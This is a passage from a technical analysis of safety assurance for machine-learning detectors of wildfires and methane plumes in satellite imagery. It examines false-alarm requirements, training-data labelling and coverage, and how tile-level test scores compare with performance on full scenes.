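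The figure of 5,000 also needs checking, because Hawkins and colleagues may have counted hot pixels rather than wildfires. According to NASA's *Discover FIRMS*, each detection marks the centre of a pixel that contains one or more fires, so one large fire can produce many detections. The 1% would then understate the share of reported fires that are false, because a false alarm is often a lone pixel. If each real fire accounted for ten detections and each false detection stood alone, the 4,948 genuine detections would represent about 495 fires, and the 52 false ones would make up almost one in ten reported fires.

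The requirement should limit both the number of false alarms, to reduce wasted journeys, and the proportion of alerts that are false, to protect trust in the alerts. It should give figures for Oregon and state whether they refer to pixels, scenes or fires.

### How false alarms become dangerous

A wasted journey does little harm on a wet day with no fires, but it can do a great deal when every crew is needed, and false alarms may well concentrate on such days. Giglio, Schroeder and Justice (2016), in *The collection 6 MODIS active fire detection algorithm and fire products*, found all their false alarms in daytime images, when sunlight and heated ground can trigger false detections, and none among 838 night-time fire pixels. A daily limit for the fire season would reveal a cluster of false alarms on the hottest afternoons that a monthly average would hide.

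The York team's other concern is that operators who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore genuine ones or turn the system off. The team does not say how many false alerts would cause this. The proportion of alerts that are false probably matters more here than the number. A dispatcher who finds one alert in a hundred false has little reason to doubt the next, but in the quiet month in the table, more than half could be false.

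FIRMS holds alerts to a higher standard than maps. In a training session, NASA (2025) explained that the service shows fire detections from geostationary satellites on its map but leaves them out of its email alerts to avoid confusion and misuse. These satellites miss more fires, raise more false alarms and locate fires less accurately than those in lower orbits.

Many alerts could also be useless to a fire service without counting as false. The system is meant to report only uncontrolled and unintentional fires, but the University of York guidance acknowledges that the network cannot tell them from deliberate ones. An alert about a farmer burning stubble is correct under the classifier's requirement, because the fire is real, even though the hazard definition treats it as a false emergency. Such fires are common. Lin and colleagues attributed 77% of detections in the US, and 43% in the Pacific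 region, to cropland burning or to a mixed group of prescribed and other fires, which includes some small wildfires. A fire service could therefore receive well under 52 false alarms a month and still send crews to many fires that need no response.

As in the Warsaw landing, the detailed requirement no longer serves the purpose of the original one. The York design addresses this problem outside the network by sending a compressed image with each alert, so that an expert can judge whether the fire needs a response. A fire service could also compare alerts with burn permits. With either approach, the requirement should limit the number of unnecessary responses as well as detections without a fire.

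### "As good as the present service" as a standard

In a footnote, the York guidance calls FIRMS the "gold standard" for false alarms and concludes that "equivalent or better performance is safe". Using an existing service as the benchmark gives developers a number to aim for, spares them from putting a value on lives or property, and prevents a new system from being worse than one that people already use. But it assumes that FIRMS is safe enough for the new purpose.

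NASA's *LANCE Disclaimer*, which covers FIRMS, advises against using the data for tactical decisions or to judge conditions at a local scale. An alert that directs a crew to a location is meant for both of these uses. The fire service may also act faster on such an alert and check it less, so the same error rate could do more harm.

The comparison also depends on which fires it includes. For misses, the York team took its 5% from Giglio and colleagues, who compared the MODIS part of FIRMS with sharper images from the same satellite. MODIS's miss rate was as low as about 5% only for one-kilometre pixels in which more than about 250 of the 30-metre pixels contained fire, an area of some 22 hectares. Across fires of all sizes, it missed 86.2%. VIIRS, the other main source for FIRMS, has smaller pixels and responds better to small fires, but the 5% does not describe its performance either. York's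 requirement applies to fires as small as 30 by 30 metres, so it is much stricter than the performance it is meant to match. The extra strictness is good for safety, but another developer could use the same standard to defend a detector that misses most small fires.

The false-alarm baseline has a similar problem. Giglio and colleagues measured a rate of 1.2% by day, but they did not count detections of steel mills and other industrial heat sources as false alarms. If a new detector reports a steel mill as a fire, the report counts towards York's limit of 52, but the baseline excludes such errors. A fair comparison would require running both detectors over the same places and dates and applying the same definitions.

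"Present" also needs a date, because otherwise the requirement would follow the service and the acceptable risk would change whenever a satellite failed. FIRMS added Landsat detections for the United States and Canada in autumn 2022, along with provisional geostationary data, according to NASA's *FIRMS* (2022). MODIS is nearing the end of its life, and a later NASA presentation listed no replacement for its morning pass.

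Parity is also not enough when the new alerts supplement the old ones. A fire service that receives both will miss fewer fires, because either system may detect fires the other misses. But it will also receive false alarms from both, possibly twice as many as before. The relevant comparison is between the fire service's total workload with and without the new system.

Other standards would give different numbers. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under this rule, matching FIRMS would not be enough if a cheap measure, such as the compressed image, could prevent many of the remaining false alarms.

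Another option is to use human performance as the benchmark. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal for self-driving cars that would require the software to recognise any object a human driver could recognise in the same distorted image. For wildfires, the comparison would be with a trained analyst looking at the same scene. This benchmark would work for finding missed fires, but it would allow any false alarm that also fools the analyst, however many crews it diverted.

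An absolute target instead starts from the harm. If each false alarm occupies a crew for four hours, 52 a month take up 208 crew-hours and 1.4 take up about six. A fire chief can judge which of these workloads the service could handle in August, and can set a limit without knowing anything about FIRMS or neural networks. AMLAS, the York method for assuring machine learning that the team followed, allows for this by taking the acceptable level of risk as an input, to be set by experts in the field or by regulation. For Oregon, the fire service is better placed than the classifier's developers to supply that number, and the existing FIRMS figures can then be used to check that the new system is no worse.

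## Specifying and checking the training data

A fire chief's limit on false alarms can be written into a contract, but the network learns only from images and their labels. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, therefore describe the data as an encoding of the requirements that developers want the network to embody, and conclude that any assurance argument has to consider the data explicitly. Hawkins and colleagues base the data part of the wildfire safety case on the same idea.

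Reviewing the data therefore replaces part of an assessor's review of the specification. For example, leaving out tiles of fires that overload the sensor omits a requirement, and mislabelling those tiles makes the requirement wrong.

Such faults are harder to find in data than in a document. A reviewer can spot two contradictory clauses, but a training program that receives two nearly identical tiles with opposite labels raises no error, and the network tends to learn a score in between. A million tiles are also too many for anyone to inspect. The York team therefore wrote data requirements that were short enough to review and checked the data against them.

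### Ten requirements for the data

The team grouped its requirements under four properties. Relevance means that the images resemble those the satellite will take, and completeness means that they cover the whole operating domain. Accuracy means that the labels are right, and balance means that each condition has a suitable share of the examples. In the table, a mask is the map of burning pixels that serves as an image's label.

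| Property | Data requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 1. Images show only the land types in the operating domain |
| | 2. Resolution, wavelength bands and image size represent those of the satellite's camera |
| | 3. Viewing angle, height and field of view represent those of the satellite |
| Completeness | 4. The data include combinations of all the in-scope conditions |
| | 5. Some images contain fires and others do not |
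| Accuracy | 6. Each mask covers the whole fire |
| | 7. No mask is over 6 pixels larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that would cover the fire |
| | 8. Every image that contains fire has correct labels |
| | 9. No label extends more than 6 pixels beyond the real fire's boundary |
| Balance | 10. Each combination of conditions has a suitable number of samples |

The published evidence for relevance covers image size and wavelength bands but not resolution, although the planned camera has finer pixels than Landsat-8. The planned CubeSats would also fly lower, at 450 kilometres, and take much narrower images. Landsat-8 orbits at 705 kilometres and photographs a strip 185 kilometres wide, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Landsat 8*. At the edge of the image, Landsat-8's line of sight is about 7 degrees from vertical and the CubeSats' is about 2. Both look almost straight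 down, so the difference probably matters little, but the safety case should make that argument.

The accuracy requirements allow errors in the labels and the network to add up. Requirement 9 lets a label extend 6 pixels beyond the real fire. The York team measured the network's location error against the labels and found it was always below 6 pixels. In the worst case, the network could mark a pixel nearly 12 pixels from the fire, or 360 metres at Landsat's resolution, and still pass both checks, even though the system's limit is 200 metres. The masks are unlikely to be that far out, but a sounder specification would divide the 6 pixels between the labels and the network.

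A balanced dataset need not contain equal numbers of each condition, since a rare condition may need fewer samples. Balancing can also mean deliberately departing from natural proportions. Pixels without fire vastly outnumber burning ones, so the York team included extra images with fire. This can distort the network's scores, as it did for Mitra, Narimani and Farajpoor (2026), whose paper *A Sentinel-2 benchmark dataset for deep-learning active-fire segmentation* describes an open dataset in which fire occupies 0.0766% of pixels. For their example network, they drew tiles with fire more often and gave burning pixels extra weight in the loss. The cutoff that then worked best was 0.99, so a score of 0.9 from this network does not mean a 90% chance of fire. Developers who rebalance their training data need realistic data to choose the cutoff.

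### The 1,800 combinations

Requirement 4 refers to the team's table of conditions, which defines the operating domain.

| Condition | In scope | Number | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land type | Temperate rainforest, agricultural, urban, industrial, grassland | 5 | Desert, sea |
| Fire size | 30 to 60 m, 60 to 90 m, 90 m or more | 3 | Under 30 m |
| Fire intensity | Above Schroeder's limits, far above them | 2 | Below them |
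| Cloud | None, under 25% of the tile, 25 to 50%, 50 to 80%, over 80% | 5 | |
| Time of day | 7 to 9 a.m., 12 to 2 p.m., 4 to 6 p.m. | 3 | Night |
| Season | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | 4 | |

Multiplying the numbers gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 combinations, and according to the team's rationale, the data should include examples of each. Fire size and intensity do not apply to images without fire, so requirement 5 adds 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 300 combinations.

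The labelled images came from *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)* (2020), which covers South America in 2018. It contains over a million patches with fire, each 128 pixels square, or about 560 per combination. But the York team concentrated on areas such as Chile and Argentina, because these contain temperate rainforest like Oregon's. Judging by file size, Chile and southern Argentina supply only about 5.5% of the fire patches, or about 30 per combination. Even these patches cannot be evenly spread, because the satellite returns every 16 days, giving at most about 23 views of most places, and fires in wet forest are rare in winter.

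Time of day is a more basic problem. Landsat 8 crosses the equator at about 10:12 a.m. local solar time and passes over Chile and Oregon within an hour of that. The table's early-morning class ends at 9 a.m. and its midday class starts at noon, so under a strict reading the Landsat images fill none of the 1,800 combinations. The error may be in the table. If the CubeSats follow orbits like Landsat's, as the design indicates, they will also pass in mid-morning, and the operating domain should include those hours. If some will pass at 8 a.m. or 5 p.m., when the sun is lower, the team needs images from another source.

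Hawkins and colleagues report that they gathered samples with various cloud levels, fire sizes and times of year, and that a review showed a good balance. They do not publish a count for any combination. Their first internal test set had 1,000 tiles, so at least 800 of the 1,800 combinations had no test tile.

Covering every combination of conditions is probably impractical. A more realistic target is to cover every pair, such as urban land with heavy cloud, or small fires in winter. There are 198 pairs, 57 of which involve the time of day. Covering only pairs would still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide. Where gaps remain, developers can collect images from other years and regions, explain why a combination cannot occur, or narrow the operating domain.

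Pasting fires from one image into another is an easier way to fill gaps. Mitra and colleagues do this in about half of their training samples to give the network more fires to learn from. A coverage table should count real images separately, because a summer fire pasted into a winter landscape would fill an empty cell but still look like a summer fire.

### When a rule makes the labels

The masks in the South American dataset come from running Schroeder's conditions over the images, not from drawing by hand. This made a dataset of this size practical, but it also passes the rule's mistakes on to any network trained on it. If the rule marks a hot factory roof as fire, a network that leaves the roof unmarked incurs a higher loss during training. During testing, the label again shows fire, so the network's correct answer counts as a miss, and a network that reproduced every label, mistakes included,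 would get a perfect score.

For *Land8Fire* (2025), a dataset from the University of Arkansas, an annotator corrected the rule's masks for 26 Landsat-8 images. Against the corrected masks, the rule scored 99.76% precision and 82.98% recall, so a perfect copy of the rule would have missed about 17% of the burning pixels. The precision figure is probably too high, because the annotator started from the rule's own masks, which makes it easy to leave doubtful pixels unchanged. The dataset also includes only patches around groups of wildfires, which leaves out most of the factories and cities where the rule raises false alarms.

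The York team knew that its masks contained errors and expected some hot urban surfaces to be labelled as fire. It checked the masks by eye against visible-range images and accepted the small amount of error it saw. Visible images are a poor basis for this check because they hardly show heat from a small fire or a roof. The Land8Fire team's network had an F1 score of 32.7% when trained on the blue, green and red bands alone, compared with 97.0% when trained on near-infrared and short-wave infrared. A person may, however, see smoke that the network could not use.

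The York requirements also conflict with each other. The classifier only has to find fires that satisfy Schroeder's conditions, so a fire that doesn't meet them does not count as a miss. Data requirement 8 has no such exception, so labels based on those conditions can fit the classifier's requirement by definition and still violate the requirement on the data.

Networks do not copy every error in their training labels. Those in *Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery* outperformed the rules that had labelled their training images. One likely reason is that random errors are hard to learn and partly cancel out over many examples. But if a rule marks a certain type of roof as fire every time, a network can learn that error as easily as it learns fire. In an independent team's tests, the York network produced many false detections in every urban image. Wrong labels may be one cause, though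 training data with few cities could have had the same effect.

### A blind review of the California labels

Mitra and colleagues measured label error more directly. Their dataset, published in September 2026, has 2,148 tiles from 25 large California wildfires, which the European Sentinel-2 satellites photographed between July 2020 and August 2026. These labels also came from a rule, which starts with pixels whose short-wave infrared reading is at least 0.35 and at least four times the near-infrared reading, then spreads by up to two pixels into neighbours that meet looser limits. The example network achieved 89.7% precision and 92.6% recall against these labels, but Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that those scores measure how well the network reproduces the rule.

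For the review, an analyst marked visible fire in 233 of the 432 test tiles without seeing the rule's masks. Working without the masks avoids the main weakness of the Arkansas corrections.

- The analyst and the rule agreed on whether a tile contained fire in 89.7% of the tiles.
- Of the separate patches of fire that the rule had marked, 88.5% overlapped an area that the analyst had also marked.
- The analyst saw no fire in about 30% of the tiles where the rule had marked some. Those tiles held about 1% of the rule's fire pixels.

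The 30% and the 1% describe the same tiles, but the 30% matters more for an alert service. The doubtful labels are mostly small, as are new fires, and each small fire would produce its own alert, however few pixels it covers. The 1% is also not the share of wrong pixels, because the tiles the analyst confirmed can contain wrong pixels too.

The analyst and the rule disagreed on about 24 tiles. In the full test set, 36% of tiles have fire labels. If the same was true of the reviewed tiles, the 30% would be about 25 tiles, which would account for practically all the disagreements. This suggests that the rule marks many fires a person cannot see, but seldom misses a whole tile of visible fire.

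The review does not establish whether the analyst or the rule was correct. Some of the unconfirmed fires may be real, because the analyst worked from a picture with less detail than the original measurements the rule used. Only one analyst judged the images, nobody checked the results against reports from the ground, and a single shared pixel was enough to confirm a patch. The figures are best read as a warning about how uncertain the smallest labels are.

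### How analysts label methane plumes

Analysts label the data in the United Nations methane archive. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes how MARS built the training data for three instruments that record detailed spectra. At least two analysts independently verified every plume, and a third had to confirm it before MARS notified a government or company. Analysts also reviewed the scenes labelled as free of methane. The largest of the three datasets, from NASA's EMIT instrument on the International Space Station, has 3,806 leaks and 5,965 locations without a leak.

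The analysts start from a map that highlights the wavelengths methane absorbs. They can also consult wind data, the positions of known oil and gas sites, a detailed picture of the ground, and earlier and later images of the same place from several instruments. Some minerals and structures look like methane on the map, but they stay in place from one image to the next, while a plume changes. Comparing images over time is therefore particularly useful, and a rule that uses only one image cannot do this.

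A second analyst is better at catching careless mistakes than mistakes both analysts are prone to make. If each analyst overlooked 10% of plumes and their lapses were unrelated, together they would miss only 1%, but both would miss a plume too faint to show on the map. A network now proposes plumes to the analysts, so they may never see the ones it misses, which would then be absent from the data used to train its successor. Regularly reviewing scenes in which the network found nothing would reduce that risk.

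This approach would not scale to a million fire patches. If two analysts each spent one minute per patch, they would need about 33,000 hours in total, or nearly 20 working years. Checking York's 1,000 test tiles this way would take about 33 hours. A reasonable compromise is to use a rule to label most of the training data, and have two people label every test tile and check a sample of the training tiles.

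### What an assessor can check

**Checking a sample of the labels** shows roughly how often they are wrong. The sample should be drawn by fire rather than by pixel, because a sample of pixels would mostly show large fires. In the California test set, patches of fewer than ten pixels make up about 64% of the fires but only 12% of the burning pixels. The sample should also include tiles labelled as having no fire, to catch overlooked fires. FIRMS detections can help identify which of these tiles to check, although the York team found FIRMS unreliable as a reference because of the time between the two satellites' passes. Reviewers should not see the existing labels. Even a careful sample can miss an error confined to one rare type of building, and reviewers cannot be sure from an image what was on the ground.

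A coverage table shows which conditions have few or no examples. It should count separate fires, because 500 tiles of one fire provide much less variety than tiles of 500 fires. Even with examples in every cell, the table does not reveal conditions that its classes omit or group too broadly. York's only forest class is temperate rainforest, but much of the forest east of Oregon's Cascade mountains is dry pine. York's largest size class also groups a fire 90 metres across with one that covers thousands of pixels.

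**Provenance records** show where each image came from, how the developers processed it, and which rule or person made its label. If someone later finds a fault in a rule, these records show which labels need replacing. The South American images carry map coordinates and keep their Landsat scene numbers, so an assessor can trace each image to the original scene. The California image files give the fire's name and the date but no coordinates. A label can be wrong even if its records are good. An assessor should also compare the records with the files. The Land8Fire article, for example, gives the number of patches as 9,000 in one place and over 20,000 in others.

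**A search for near-duplicates** shows whether the test set repeats any of the training data. In the South American dataset, a new patch starts every 64 pixels, so a pixel can appear in four patches. If developers put 80% of such patches into the training set at random, about 99% of the test pixels that appear in four patches would also be in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues took their first internal test set from the same dataset as their training data and do not describe how they kept overlapping patches apart.

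Cassimon, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Classifier for Active Fire Detection from Multispectral Satellite Imagery*, split the pixels of 20 images at random into training and test sets, so a test pixel could show the same fire at the same moment as neighbouring pixels in the training set. The labels came from a threshold rule. Many of the 34,295 small networks they trained scored between 99% and 100% on the test pixels. These scores show that the networks could reproduce the rule on those 20 images, but they are little evidence of how well the networks would perform on other fires.

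Other teams divided their data in larger units, though each method leaves something in common between the two sets.

| Dataset | Unit kept together | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Cassimon and colleagues | Single pixel | The same fire at the same moment |
| Land8Fire | Group of patches from one fire or area | Similar landscapes, the same annotator |
| Mitra and colleagues | Named wildfire | Neighbouring landscapes |
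| Růžička and colleagues, EMIT | Period of about a month | The same gas site at a later date |
| Růžička and colleagues, other two instruments | Place | The same season |

In the California dataset, for example, the Castle and Windy fires burned a year apart in the same national forest. Data from one was used to choose the network's settings, and data from the other to test it. An assessor can find overlaps like this by comparing coordinates, and copied images by comparing pixels. Neither check detects labels that share a source. If one rule labelled both sets, the test labels will repeat the rule's mistakes, however far apart the fires were.

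## Testing the classifier at the scale at which it will be used

Developers usually test a network on tiles, but a fire service receives alerts from whole scenes, day after day. A network can therefore pass a test on clean, well-separated images and still disappoint its users. Hawkins and colleagues tested the Oregon wildfire network first on labelled tiles, then on full scenes of Oregon, then on images chosen by an independent team, and finally in simulated satellite passes. Most of the problems appeared in the last two steps.

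### One thousand tiles

The first test used 1,000 labelled tiles from the South American dataset. The team scored them by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the area the network marked with the area marked in the label:

IoU = area marked in both / area marked in either

The team calculated IoU separately for fire and for ground without fire, and the two averaged 0.93. Ground without fire fills most of nearly every tile, so its IoU is usually close to 1. The IoU for fire alone was therefore probably nearer 0.86.

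The team counted a miss when the fire IoU fell below 0.3 and a false alarm when the no-fire IoU fell below 0.99, which gave eight misses and no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network found 99.2% of the visible fires, but that figure is based on eight misses among all 1,000 tiles, and they do not say how many contained fire. The network missed 1.6% of the tiles with fire if there were 500 of them, and 5%, the most that the requirement allows, if there were only 160. The developers had deliberately added images with fire to their data, so the network probably passed, but by an unknown margin.

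The rule for misses also works by tile rather than by fire. Suppose a tile contains a fire of 40 pixels, which the network marks perfectly, and another of four pixels, which it misses. The fire IoU is 0.91, so the tile counts as a success.

The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 of them as fire in a tile without fire and still keep its no-fire IoU above 0.99. Those pixels cover about two hectares, enough to contain a large factory roof. Taken literally, the rule for misses would count such a mark as a miss, because the fire IoU would be zero, so some of the eight misses may be small false alarms.

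One thousand tiles also cover less ground than a single satellite image, which the network receives as about 1,430 tiles. Covering Oregon each day would take about 390 images, or nearly 560,000 tiles. A network that raised a false alarm on one tile in 10,000 would probably raise none in a test of 1,000 tiles. In service, it would raise about 56 a day, more than the requirement allows in a month.

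Cutting a scene into tiles can cause errors. The team's first network worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. The team attributed this to a shortage of training examples in which a tile's edge cuts through a fire, and moved to tiles of 48 by 48 pixels. Their second test covered the whole process. Software cut large Landsat-8 images of Oregon into 1,428 tiles each, ran the network on every tile and reassembled the results. The team compared the results with the images by eye and found no missed fires. The images had no labels, so an inspector could have overlooked the same faint fires as the network.

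### Independent images and the urban failure

The third test used verification data, which testers gather independently of the developers to look for realistic failures. People from another organisation collected the images, choosing a region to represent each type of land: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairie for grassland. They used FIRMS to find images with fires, added others without, and varied the size of the fires and the amount of cloud. The developers did not know which images contained fire.

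Every urban image failed, each with many false detections. Only one other image failed, because the network's mask did not line up with the fire, and the team had not found out why.

The network raised no false alarms on the developers' own tiles but many in every picture of a city. The independent test was clearly worth the effort, although it left gaps. Its small fires were under 30 metres across, which is outside the operating domain, and its large ones were over 100 metres. It included no fires between 30 and 90 metres, a range that covers two of the domain's three size classes. Choosing fires from FIRMS also favours those that an existing satellite service can already detect.

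Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limitation. Because the operating domain includes urban areas, the developers must either exclude them or retrain the network and repeat the tests.

Removing cities would be a problem for infrastructure operators, because substations, rail yards and gas terminals often stand in or beside built-up areas and have the same metal roofs and concrete as the buildings around them. The network might still raise alerts for a power line through a forest, but not for the substation at the edge of town where the line ends. The results for industrial land are more encouraging, but an image from an industrial region may not show a refinery or a steel mill. An operator should ask for tests on images of its own sites, including images from hot days without a fire.

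The failure also does not prove that learning was to blame. Schroeder's threshold rule mistakes factories for fires too, and Hawkins and colleagues report no results for it on the same images. Running a conventional detector alongside the network would take little extra work and show which errors come from the task and which from the training.

### Simulated passes over Oregon

In the fourth test, the network ran in a simulation of the satellite's hardware and processed real Landsat-8 images of Oregon, as if the satellite were passing overhead. It made 921 separate detections.

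The team had planned to check these against FIRMS detections for the same places and dates, but dropped the plan because too much time separated the Landsat images from the VIIRS images behind those detections. A fire can start, spread or die down in between, so the two systems could disagree without either being wrong. FIRMS would also have been a poor check on location, because it places VIIRS fires only to within about 375 metres, and the alert system has to be accurate to within 200 metres.

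The team instead inspected the detections by eye, using a display in which burning pixels appear bright blue. Many pixels were a duller blue and could have been weak fires or warm ground, so the team counted the errors three times, with increasingly strict rules.

| Approach | Treatment of doubtful pixels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Accepts the network's answer | 0 | 0 |
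| Moderate | Counts some dull unmarked pixels as misses, and some small isolated detections as false | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | Counts even very dull unmarked pixels as misses, and rejects more of the isolated detections | 7 | 96 |

The generous count is weak evidence, because it resolves nearly every doubt in the network's favour. The network comfortably meets its limit on misses under all three approaches, but whether it meets the limit of 52 false alarms a month depends on the approach. One approach gives 27 and another gives 96, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as marginally over, although 96 exceeds the limit by 85%. Those 96 false alarms are 10.4% of the 921 detections. The published figure of 9.44% is consistent with adding the 96 to the 921 before dividing.

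Neither count can be compared directly with a monthly limit, because the team does not say how much operating time the simulated passes represent. If they represent one day, 27 false alarms a day would exceed the limit on the second day. A test report should give the number of scenes and the period they represent. The testers should also write the rules for doubtful pixels before they see the network's output, so that nobody can choose rules that make the network pass.

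A better reference is possible when two satellites image the same place at nearly the same time. In *Construction and Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Near-Real-Time Fire Detection*, Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026) matched VIIRS detections with images taken within three minutes of them. They could do this because their detectors use a European weather satellite that stays above the same part of the Earth and takes an image every ten minutes. A satellite that passes once a day rarely provides such a match, so developers of a classifier that uses one may need aircraft, cameras or fire-service records.

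### From methane tiles to full scenes

The methane system gives a clearer measure of how performance differs between tiles and full scenes, because Růžička and colleagues ran the same detectors on both. They used images from the EMIT instrument, whose scenes measure about 77 by 75 kilometres.

All the detectors begin with the kind of methane map that the MARS analysts use. A conventional calculation called a matched filter produces this map, which shows the apparent methane above the background level in parts per million times metres (ppm·m). Roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and dunes can also produce high values. The threshold baseline marks every pixel above 500 ppm·m and then removes isolated specks. The network is a U-Net with about 6.7 million weights. It receives the methane map and an ordinary colour picture, so it can learn to disregard a high value over a solar farm, for example.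 The ensemble averages the outputs of five such networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

The tile test used 824 tiles with a plume and 884 without. The ensemble had a pixel-level precision of 80% and recall of 55%, compared with 39% and 17% for the baseline. The team then ran the detectors on 200 full scenes containing 311 leaks, and counted a leak as found if any marked area overlapped its label.

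| Detector | Leaks found | Leaks missed | False alarms | False alarms per scene | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold baseline | 225 | 86 | 79,273 | 396 | 0.3% |
| Single network (average of five) | 213 | 98 | 3,565 | 18 | 6% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 207 | 104 | 1,501 | 7.5 | 12% |

On full scenes, about one in eight of the ensemble's alerts was real, compared with the four in five that a reader might expect from the tile results alone.

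Part of the difference comes from counting alerts instead of pixels. A detector might find ten real plumes of 200 pixels each and also mark 100 false ones of five pixels each. Of the 2,500 marked pixels, 2,000 are correct, which gives a precision of 80%. But only ten of the 110 alerts are true, which gives a precision of about 9%.

The rarity of leaks lowers the figure further. Let *s* be the share of tiles that contain a leak, *r* the share of those in which the detector finds it, and *f* the share of empty tiles in which it raises a false alarm. If each tile produces at most one alert, then:

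share of alerts that are true = *rs* / [*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)]

With *r* = 70% and *f* = 5%, the result is 93% when half the tiles contain a leak, 42% when one in 20 does, and 12% when one in 100 does. The detector is equally good in all three cases, and only the share of tiles that contain a leak changes. The developers chose that share in the test.

Full scenes also include cities, rivers and mountains, which were rare in the training tiles because those came mostly from places with oil, gas or other infrastructure that emits methane. Růžička and colleagues think this explains many of the false alarms, and suggest that averaging the outputs of several networks helps because they tend to differ on unfamiliar ground. The change of units and the rarity of leaks affect a threshold algorithm just as much, but unfamiliar ground is a particular problem for a learned classifier.

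Tile scores can mislead developers even when they are only choosing between two versions of a network. Using five networks instead of one raised the F1 score on tiles only from 63 to 65, but it removed 58% of the false alarms on full scenes. Adding wind data to the single network also raised the tile F1 score slightly, but the average number of false alarms rose from 3,565 to 5,644. This increase may be due to chance, because the counts varied widely between training runs.

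The full-scene test was a much better guide to real use. In the first 11 months of operation, analysts confirmed 1,990 of the plumes the ensemble proposed in EMIT data, rejected 12,469, and found another 707 plumes themselves. About 14% of the checked proposals were real, close to the 12% in the test, and the ensemble found 74% of the known plumes, compared with 67% in the test. Analysts had not yet checked another 81,900 proposals. If all of these proved false, the share of proposals that were real would fall to about 2%. The 707 missed plumes also exclude any that both the ensemble and the analysts overlooked.

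### When the detector that is harder to assure performs better

An engineer can explain every step of the threshold baseline, but it raises too many alerts to be usable in an alert service. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need about 1,320 hours to check the 200 scenes, compared with 28 hours for the ensemble. The ensemble has 53 times fewer false alarms but finds 18 fewer leaks. A buyer who rejected the ensemble because its weights are unreadable would get a detector that is easier to review but much less useful.

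The network's advantage over the baseline depends partly on how carefully the developers tuned the baseline. Růžička and colleagues removed specks using a window of only three by three pixels. They note that a larger window would remove more noise but also some real plumes. They also used the same limit of 500 for all three matched filters they tried.

In *A Fast Methane Detection Pipeline on Board Satellites*, Herec, Růžička and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional filter on 52 full EMIT scenes, including cities and solar farms chosen because they resemble methane. They tuned the filter's threshold to those same scenes and found that 1,200 worked best. For strong plumes, the filter reached an F1 score of 62.9%. A small network scored 50.9% at its standard threshold and 62.6% after they lowered the threshold to suit the new data.

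The two methods were therefore about equal when each had its best setting. But the team found those settings using the test labels, which nobody has in operation. Across all possible settings, the area under the precision-recall curve was 67.5% for the network and 35.5% for the original filter, so the network depends less on finding exactly the right limit. These scores are calculated per pixel, so they do not show how many alerts an analyst would receive. They suggest that some of the 53-fold difference came from a weak baseline. A safety case that uses such a comparison to justify a network should show that somebody competent tuned the conventional detector on separate data.

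Learned fire detectors can improve on threshold products by missing fewer fires rather than by raising fewer false alarms. Vanunu and colleagues compared three learned detectors with the two standard threshold products for the same weather satellite. The learned detectors had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.61, against 0.25 and 0.38 for the threshold products, because they found more fires. Their precision was slightly lower, at 0.72 to 0.79 compared with 0.83 and 0.81, so a slightly larger share of the pixels they reported was false. In Germany, where most of the fires were weak, one network detected 604 fire pixels and the better threshold product detected 65.

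Detection speed matters more to a fire service than per-pixel accuracy, and the results were closer on speed. Of 20 large European fires, that network detected eight an average of 70 minutes before the better threshold product, and the other 12 at the same time. The accuracy scores used VIIRS as the reference, so detecting a real fire that VIIRS missed would count as a false alarm.

A fire chief might accept slightly more false alarms in return for an hour's warning, but an operator who already receives too many alerts might not. The comparison therefore needs both the false-alarm rate and the warning time, measured on the same scenes, with acceptable limits set in advance.

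### Why neighbouring images inflate the score

All these results depend on keeping the test data separate from the training data, and ensuring that the two sets share no pixels is not enough. Nearby places look alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Two tiles from the same valley share its soil, crops and weather, so a network trained on one is more likely to classify the other correctly.

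Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the effect can be. They trained a model to estimate the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite and climate data, using measurements of 11.8 million trees grouped into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They tested it by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and holds back each part in turn while the model trains on the others.

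The model appeared to explain 53% of the variation in tree mass when the squares were divided at random. Under spatial cross-validation, which holds back whole clusters of neighbouring squares, that figure fell to 14%, and the typical error was almost as large as that of guessing the average. Once the nearest training square was more than 100 kilometres away, the model explained almost none of the variation.

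The team found the cause when another model, trained only on map coordinates, did equally well. The satellite and climate data were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres, so the first model could copy values from nearby squares without learning much about the forest.

*Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment* (Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness in image-processing networks. A methane-detection network could learn that a certain compressor station leaks and then report methane whenever that station appears in an image. For this reason, Růžička and colleagues left geographical coordinates out of the version they deployed, although including them had reduced false alarms in the test.

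A threshold rule has too few adjustable numbers to store details of thousands of places, so its score on a nearby scene is usually a fair guide to its score on a distant one with similar ground. For a learned classifier, how the developers split the data into training and test sets can matter more than the score itself.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that test data need not always be far from the training data. If labelled points are spread evenly over a region, most places on the finished map lie near one of them. Holding back a whole block forces the model to predict far from any training point, which it would seldom have to do in use, so the test exaggerates its errors. They recommend a probability sample instead, in which testers draw locations at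 random from the whole area, with a known chance of selecting each, and check the map there. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if neighbouring places are alike.

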